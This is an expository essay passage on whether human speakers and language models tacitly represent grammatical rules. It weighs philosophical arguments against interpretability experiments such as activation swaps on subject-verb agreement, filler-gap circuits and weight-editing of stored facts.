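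Devitt disputes that human speakers represent their grammar. He and Kim Sterelny compare speaking a language to riding a bicycle. According to de Sousa, a cyclist stays upright by turning the handlebars so that the curvature of the bicycle's path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of its speed. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help them much.

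Boucher and Gold think this comparison misses important differences. Someone who wants to cycle can see what cycling is and knows roughly what to practise, but a baby cannot identify speaking English as a skill and then set out to acquire it. Even dividing a continuous stream of sound into words is a substantial task. These are good reasons to doubt that language is a skill like any other, but they don't show that children represent rules. Boucher and Gold themselves argue that most of Chomsky's programme could survive without such representations.

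In *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, Pereplyotchik (2011) uses experiments to defend the claim, against Devitt, that grammatical rules are represented. The paper begins with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In one experiment, people read "The man admired Don's of sketch the landscape", whose word order is impossible. A response appeared at the front left of the brain about 125 milliseconds after the word "of". A sentence about "Don's headache of the landscape", which has an acceptable structure but makes no sense, produced a different response after about 400 milliseconds. When a German sentence contained both kinds of error, only the early response appeared. The natural interpretation is that people analyse structure first.

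Another experiment tested whether people repeat structures as well as words and meanings. Participants read sentences aloud and then described pictures of someone giving something to someone. After reading "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store", they were more likely to use the pattern "gave a toy to Oliver" than "gave Oliver a toy". The IBM sentence describes movement to a place, not a gift, and shares hardly any words with the description, so participants seem to have repeated its grammatical structure.

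These results are strong evidence that people form inner representations of the structure of sentences, but weaker evidence that they represent the rules that build those structures. A machine with fixed wiring could also detect an impossible order within milliseconds, and a recently used circuit could be easier to use again. Pereplyotchik therefore needs a further argument. He surveys computer models of how people analyse sentences, and finds that all the plausible ones imply that the rules are represented. He allows some of these representations to be implicit, and argues that a mechanism can still draw on them "as data". But the weaker the standard for implicit representation, the harder it is to exclude a calculator's adding circuit.

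Requiring an explicit representation has the opposite drawback. Suppose an engineer replaces the relay's fixed wiring with a punched-card reader. One card holds the rule "light *is* for singular and *are* for plural", which the machine looks up each time. The machine now represents its rule explicitly, as does a calculator that runs a stored program, but this gives it no more understanding of what a verb is. If Devitt is right, human speakers don't represent their grammatical rules explicitly, so they would fail the test that this machine passes.

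### Which requirements exclude too much

The table applies each requirement to the three cases, assuming that the relay and the calculator have fixed wiring.

| Requirement | Relay | Pocket calculator | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal conformity is enough | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Many interacting axioms | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Connections with concepts, perception and speech | Fails | Fails | Passes, unless she needs a linguist's concepts |
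| States help to explain a person's knowledge | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| States are themselves ordinary beliefs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The rule is explicitly represented | Fails | Fails | Disputed |

Only Peacocke's connections and Evans's link with knowledge exclude both devices while plausibly including speakers. Whatever meets one of these requirements usually meets the other, but a relay inside a person could meet only one. Suppose an injury leaves a woman able to recognise plural subjects but unable to choose between *is* and *are*. A surgeon implants the relay so that her recognition of a plural supplies the current, and the relay's arm brings the right verb to mind. The relay then helps to explain how she knows that "the keys" goes with *are*, which is the kind of role Evans requires.

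But if the relay works only when she speaks, she may still not notice the error when someone else says "the keys is". Peacocke wanted the same state to serve speaking and understanding, so the surgeon would have to add a second wire, from the arm to whatever the speaker uses to check sentences she hears. An engineer who tested the relay on its own would get the same four results before the operation, after it, and after the second wire was added.

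## What intervention experiments on language models establish

In the relay, a person set the subject's number by turning a knob. A language model must compute whether the subject is singular or plural and carry the result past any intervening words to the point where it predicts the verb. Researchers have traced grammatical number along this route inside a model and changed it partway.

### Subject and verb

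In 2018 and 2019, researchers used intervention experiments to find components that control agreement in LSTMs, an older type of network, and by 2021 others were intervening on the type of model used today. Recent studies isolate much smaller parts of a model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The test sentences come in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model gets a pair right if it makes *is* more probable than *are* after the singular subject and less probable after the plural one. It got 94.8% of 192 pairs right, and its errors occurred when the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

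Yao and colleagues used 400 other pairs to search for the components responsible and found 18 units and one attention head (a part of the attention mechanism that carries information from one word to another). Ten of the units are highly active at the subject when it is plural. The head carries the number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight units raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

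On average, the unaltered model favoured the right verb by odds of about 32 to 1, and changing the subject in the sentence itself reversed these odds. The researchers then left the sentence alone and gave only the 18 units and the head the activations they have on the partner sentence. The model now favoured the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. In log odds, the average went from 3.48 to −2.29, while a complete reversal would have taken it to −3.48. The swap therefore achieved

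(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

of the reversal. In a separate test, replacing the activations with their averages over many sentences reduced the odds for the right verb to about 2 to 1, which removes 78% of the original preference.

The same components also matter in sentences that played no part in the search:

| Words between subject and verb | Pairs | Reversal from swapping | Preference lost on removal |
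|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("to the cabinet") | 192 | 83% | 78% |
| Relative clause with a subject gap | 192 | 89% | 86% |
| Relative clause with an object gap | 192 | 80% | 76% |
| None | 32 | 78% | 67% |
| Various (sentences from Wikipedia) | 80 | 82% | 73% |

This is good evidence of a causal common factor. One small set of components contributes to the verb whatever the noun and whatever follows it, and activations from one type of sentence can control the verb in another. However, the circuit fails when an adverb comes before the verb, and activations from sentences with nothing between subject and verb have only a weak effect when swapped into other types.

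After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already got 99.0% of the pairs right, but grammatical number was carried by two heads other than the one in the final circuit. That head had become the most important by step 18,000. Testing only the model's verbs would have revealed almost nothing of this change. There may have been no change at level 1.5, since a mechanism can draw on the same information after its parts change.

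The experiment is also evidence about which rule the network embodies. At the subject, the ten units respond about as much to singular nouns as to words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise find that Pythia-70M marks the plural and represents the singular by the absence of a mark, and they report the same for two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that some of the features Pythia-70M marks on plural nouns have no effect on the verb. A correct list of what the model registers about a noun would therefore include information it does not use for agreement.

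Work on other languages makes it less likely that the common factor responds only to a form, such as the *s* at the end of *keys*. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned a direction for a grammatical contrast in one language and used it for swaps in others. They did this for number agreement, the gender of pronouns and filler-gap sentences, with fifteen languages, four models and 100 test pairs for each evaluation. The languages include English and Bulgarian, which use different alphabets.

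Directions generally transferred between languages, and better between those with similar grammar. As a control, the researchers kept the phrases with *man* and *men* but measured the probabilities of *dog* and *run* instead of two verb forms. The swaps had significantly less effect in this control, and when the researchers applied a direction for one grammatical contrast to another. The directions also worked with new verb forms. This counts against the explanation that the model matched words instead of grammar, which was possible because the sentences in different languages were close translations.

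Models may use number for other rules as well. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined 67 English phenomena in seven models and found that subject-verb, determiner-noun (*these keys*) and pronoun-antecedent agreement depend on overlapping sets of units. This overlap doesn't show that a single state serves all three kinds of agreement, but we would expect a speaker who drew on the information that a noun is plural to use it in all of them.

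For the rule of agreement, then, the evidence goes well beyond behavioural conformity, and there is some reason to think that the common factor carries information about grammatical number and not just about spelling. These experiments did not test Peacocke's connections, because they measured only which word came next.

### Fillers and gaps

The other well-studied case is the dependency between a filler and a gap. In "I know who the man liked", the filler *who* is the object of *liked*, and the gap is the empty place after the verb, where an object would normally go. This sentence is complete, whereas "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as *him*. Many theories hold that the same dependency occurs in questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). If one rule helps derive all of these constructions, Davies's requirement predicts a single factor common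 to them all.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this prediction on seven constructions in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. For each construction they used 200 sentence pairs, each with one sentence that had a filler and one that did not. They learned a single direction in the model's activations, chosen so that swapping the values along it between paired sentences changed the expected continuation from *him* to a full stop, or the reverse. In the most informative version, they learned the direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. Each test used 400 new sentences for the smallest model and 96 for the others.

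The result is the increase in the log odds of the continuation that suits the source sentence, so 0 means no effect and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. One control applied the learned directions to subject-verb agreement. Another used sentences that differ in whether the verb takes an object, such as "the man ran" and "the man liked". These call for the same continuations as the filler-gap sentences, a full stop or *him*, but contain no filler. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly more effect on filler-gap constructions than on either control at every position tested, even when the construction was new.

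The common factor is less general than the linguists' rule. The rule applies to both *who* and *what*, but the swaps worked much better between two sentences about people, or two about things, than between one of each. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that the average score at the verb in the smallest language model was about 11.2 when the two sentences matched and 6.9 when they did not. Some of this gap may come from the continuations, since *him* suits people and *it* suits things. Scores at the verb in that language model did not differ significantly according to whether the construction had been used to learn the direction. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to the middle of longer ones, such as "who the nurse said that the man liked", and transfer recovered only towards the final verb.

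Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, repeated the comparison without learning any directions, instead swapping the complete output of one component at a time. They used 200 examples for each construction. In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads carried the effect of the filler in all seven constructions, and the pattern also appeared in naturally occurring sentences. Learned directions did worse because their effects often failed to carry over to new words and sentence patterns. These results support the existence of a common factor but give a reason to distrust the particular direction a search finds.

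Kumon and Yanaka ran the same test on *any*, which needs a suitable word earlier in the sentence. "No student has liked any" can begin a sentence, but "The student has liked any" is odd. Linguists have tried to find one condition that covers negation, questions, conditionals and the other contexts that permit *any*. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found no mechanism common to them all. So if a model uses *any* correctly in all eight and a linguist states a single rule for it, these experiments support only the claim that the model's behaviour conforms to that rule. The negative result also makes the positive one more credible, since the method evidently does not find a shared mechanism wherever linguists expect one.

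How much two constructions share also depends on training. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of twelve. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalization ("The book, the student read"), which is rare in English. Directions learned on questions scored 10.6 when tested on questions and 6.2 when tested on topicalization. Directions learned on topicalization scored 9.8 on topicalization and 7.8 on questions. The model seems to have handled the two constructions partly in a shared way and partly in ways specific to each, so "the rule is one common factor" is only partly true of it.

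A full grammar also has to state where a filler cannot have a gap. The sentence "I know what she hates art and loves" is bad because the gap is inside one of two phrases joined by *and*. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found that models have a general filler-gap mechanism that is blocked in such cases, and located directions involved in the blocking. The strength of the blocking varies with the content of the joined phrases and correlates with how acceptable the sentences are for the model. This looks like two interacting principles, one of which applies in degrees, so a grammar with a simple prohibition would describe it only roughly.

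### Effects larger than the network's own

The searches for filler-gap directions rewarded any change that made the desired continuation more probable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this reward can produce effects larger than the network's own, which the paper measures by copying a whole state from the source, a step that requires no learning. In one example, a small Qwen model predicts *great* or *terrible* after a film review. Swapping one learned direction in the model's final state shifted the prediction three times as far as replacing the entire review.

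A part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole because the rest may have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. Swapping the full output of the attention head in Pythia-1B achieves 68% of the reversal from *is* to *are*. Yao and colleagues also learned a single direction within that output. Swapping that direction alone achieves 71.5%, while the other 255 dimensions contribute −3.3%, for a total of 68.2%. The extra 3.3 points come from leaving out those dimensions, so they are not evidence that the direction isolates subject number more cleanly.

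The filler-gap scores may therefore exaggerate what the models normally do, but exaggeration alone doesn't explain the difference between the target constructions and the controls. A direction that only pushed the model towards a full stop should also have succeeded with *ran* and *liked*, where the continuations were the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz also removed most of the excess by training the search to match the effect that the network itself produces, instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

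Grant and colleagues raise the related worry that a swap may activate dormant pathways by putting the network in a state it never enters by itself. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened in particular published cases.

Moving an altered state back to a blend of states that plural sentences naturally produce can reduce the risk. Swapping complete components between nearly identical sentences also helps, since each component then receives activations that it has on a real sentence. But the combination may still be new. In Yao and colleagues' swap, 18 units and a head are set for *keys* while the rest of the network processes *key*. Averaging out the unaltered components also removes most of the preference, which is separate evidence that the model normally relies on them, although averaging creates unusual states of its own.

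### Budding's argument

Philosophers can use such results to ask whether a language model has tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can have it, because they can meet Davies's three conditions once the condition of syntactic structure is weakened.

Semantic description is the easiest condition for a language model to meet, because the model's inputs and outputs are strings of words, and words refer to things by convention. This reading of the condition is generous, since it allows the meaning to come from the people who use the words. On this reading, the clerk who sorts printed sentences into trays that an observer has labelled would also meet the condition. Budding leaves open what more, if anything, Davies meant by a semantic description.

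Davies required an identical property for syntactic structure, but Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings be near each other in the model's embedding space. The embedding layer, which comes first, turns each word into a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training puts words that occur in similar contexts close together, and such words tend to have similar meanings. Budding argues that the layer therefore groups inputs by meaning, and that nearby inputs then tend to go through the same later processing. If so, nearness serves the same function as the shared property.

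Nearness is a doubtful substitute for the shared property Davies asked for when the subject is grammar. *Key* and *keys* occur in similar contexts, so their representations should be fairly close together, while those of *keys* and *giraffes* should be far apart. Yet the agreement rule groups *keys* with *giraffes*. Plural nouns can share a value along one direction, however far apart they are otherwise. A shared value is much closer to what Davies wanted, so a defender of tacit grammar may not need to weaken his condition as far as Budding does.

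Davies's example, the word *coffee*, is also less troublesome at the first layer than he expected, because a language model looks up the same list of numbers for *coffee* each time the word occurs. Context changes those numbers only in later layers. Budding's weaker condition is more useful when two inputs express the same fact in different words. Such cases provide her evidence for the remaining condition, causal systematicity.

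### Editing a fact

The evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who changed stored facts by changing a model's weights. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", and the researchers want it to say "Rome" instead. They proceed as follows:

1. They disturb the activations so that the model loses the right answer, and then restore them a few at a time. The activations whose restoration brings back "Paris" show where the fact may be stored. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to blocks of units in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject ("Tower").
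2. They treat a table of weights W in such a block as a memory. The pattern k that reaches it at "Tower" is the key, and the pattern Wk that comes out is the value.
3. They search for a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome".
4. They add a correction Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same procedure to a different type of language model. The simplest correction of this kind shows why an edit can spread to some inputs and spare others. Let d be the difference between the new value and the old one, v − Wk. If one chooses Δ so that the key k gains exactly d, the output for any other key k′ changes by

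d · (k · k′) / (k · k).

A paraphrase that produces the same key gets the whole change. A key at right angles to k gets none, and one in between gets part of it. Meng and colleagues use a refined version that accounts for how keys usually vary. Budding's appeal to nearness works well here, because two prompts about the tower need only produce similar keys.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 facts and on GPT-J with 2,000. They measured generalisation as the share of paraphrases on which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and it was 96.4% for GPT-2 XL and 99.1% for GPT-J. They measured specificity as the share of prompts about related subjects, such as other sights in Paris, on which the old answer remains more probable, and it was 75.4% and 78.9%. GPT-2 XL's specificity was only 78.1% before any edit, so editing lowered it by 2.7 percentage points.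 Ordinary retraining gave GPT-J the new fact every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about related subjects wrong.

Budding would expect this pattern from a causal common factor, but not from a network that had memorized each prompt separately. She also reports that a model edited to place the tower in Berlin produced text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, which goes beyond paraphrasing the edited fact. She calls the evidence preliminary.

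Such an edit comes closer to testing an axiom than a swap does. Replacing the state for the Eiffel Tower with the state for the Brandenburg Gate would affect only the current prompt, whereas an edit also changes how the model handles later prompts about the tower. The edit corresponds to revising the axiom for "a" and then checking all the sentences that contain "a".

The match is imperfect because the sentences that change in Meng and colleagues' main test all express the same fact, whereas Evans's axiom for "a" contributes to ten different facts, about baldness, happiness and so on. A model could store its facts about the Eiffel Tower as a list, with a separate common factor for the many paraphrases of each fact, and still have nothing that corresponds to an axiom for the tower's name.

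An edit to grammar could provide a better test. *Committee* takes a singular verb in American English but often a plural one in British English. A researcher could edit a model's weights using only the prompt "The committee" and the continuation *are*. If the edit changes a common factor for the noun's number, the model should also start to prefer *were* and *have*, and perhaps *themselves*, while still using singular verbs after *family*. If only the preference for *are* changes, the edit has just added one entry to a list of words that can follow *committee*.

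### Does an edit find the fact?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) repeated Meng and colleagues' work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact. They warn that a successful edit in a suggested place doesn't show that this is the best place to edit, or that one has to edit there. This weakens the claim that tracing finds the common factor. Budding accepts the point and suggests that the factor may be spread over several layers, since networks often do similar work in more than one layer.

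A more troubling possibility for her argument is that the edit adds a new association that overrides the old one but leaves it intact elsewhere in the model. This could happen because the search for a new value only has to find one that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit would then not have revised the mechanism that used to produce "Paris", and the edited model's behaviour would be poor evidence about how the original model worked.

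Even an override can affect all the paraphrases only if they already produce similar patterns where the edit changes the weights. So the generalisation figure is still evidence that the paraphrases share a state for the subject, and perhaps for what the prompt asks about it. It is weaker evidence that the original fact was stored there. One could look for the old fact by averaging out the new association after the edit. If "Paris" returned, the edit would have covered up the fact instead of changing it.

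### How approximate is too approximate?

None of these scores reaches 100%, and Davies had expected an axiom to describe a distributed network only approximately. Budding grants that some edits may miss a common factor altogether, or that such factors may not have sharp boundaries. Because many processes use the same units, changing one fact can also alter others.

Part of the shortfall in Pythia-1B arises because Yao and colleagues wanted a small circuit and chose only 18 of the roughly 110,000 units on the same route. Swapping all of these units together with the head achieves 88% of the reversal, only five percentage points more than the small circuit. Another head, in layer 15, and some units at the preposition also carry number, so the rest of the reversal may depend on a second route for the same information. In that case, the description would be incomplete but not false.

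The failure with adverbs is more serious. The agreement rule doesn't mention adverbs, so if the mechanism works differently when one comes before the verb, the rule groups together cases that the model may treat separately. The difference between people and things in filler-gap sentences raises the same problem. Boguraev and colleagues reply that it is unclear how systematic a behaviour has to be to count as following a rule, and that human syntax is variable too. That is a fair warning against holding models to a higher standard than people, but it leaves open whether a score of 6.9 instead of 11.2 comes from one mechanism that works less well with unfamiliar material or from two that partly overlap. Kumon and Yanaka's three heads are evidence for one mechanism, at least for carrying the filler's effect to the verb.

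### Writing a sentence and judging one

Peacocke wanted the same state to serve a speaker in both producing and perceiving sentences. The experiments don't establish this for language models, because a model computes the probability of a sentence from the same next-word predictions that it uses for writing. Schiffman flipped the agreement direction while models wrote freely. Kumon and Yanaka altered their three heads and then used BLiMP, a test in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. A state that changes the next-word predictions will affect both the writing and the BLiMP scores without connecting two abilities.

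Another of Kumon and Yanaka's tests comes closer to showing that the model draws on grammatical information. They multiplied the activations of the three heads by a constant and found that strengthening them improved performance on filler-gap sentences, on agreement across intervening phrases, and on HANS. HANS is a different task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and depends on who did what to whom. But strengthening a signal doesn't change its content. Swapping it for a signal with different content would be a stricter test, because we could predict which answer should change and to what.

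Yao and colleagues' circuit would be a good place to test whether the state a model uses to choose a verb when writing is also used when it judges a sentence. A researcher could ask a model whether "The key to the cabinet are rusty" is correct English and, while it processes *key*, set the ten plural-sensitive units to the activations they have for *keys*. If the same state is used for both, the answer should change from no to yes, and for "The key to the cabinet is rusty" it should change from yes to no. Pythia-1B probably can't answer such questions well enough, so she would first have to find the corresponding units in a model that can.

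She should also ask what the key opens, since a changed answer would suggest that the swap had damaged the noun instead of altering its number. Finally, she could ask how many keys there are. If the verdict on the grammar changes but this answer does not, the state carries the noun's number but is not connected to how the model handles the number of things the sentence is about. If both change, the state has more of the connections that Peacocke describes. If only the choice of the next verb changes, the circuit resembles the implanted relay before the surgeon added the second wire.
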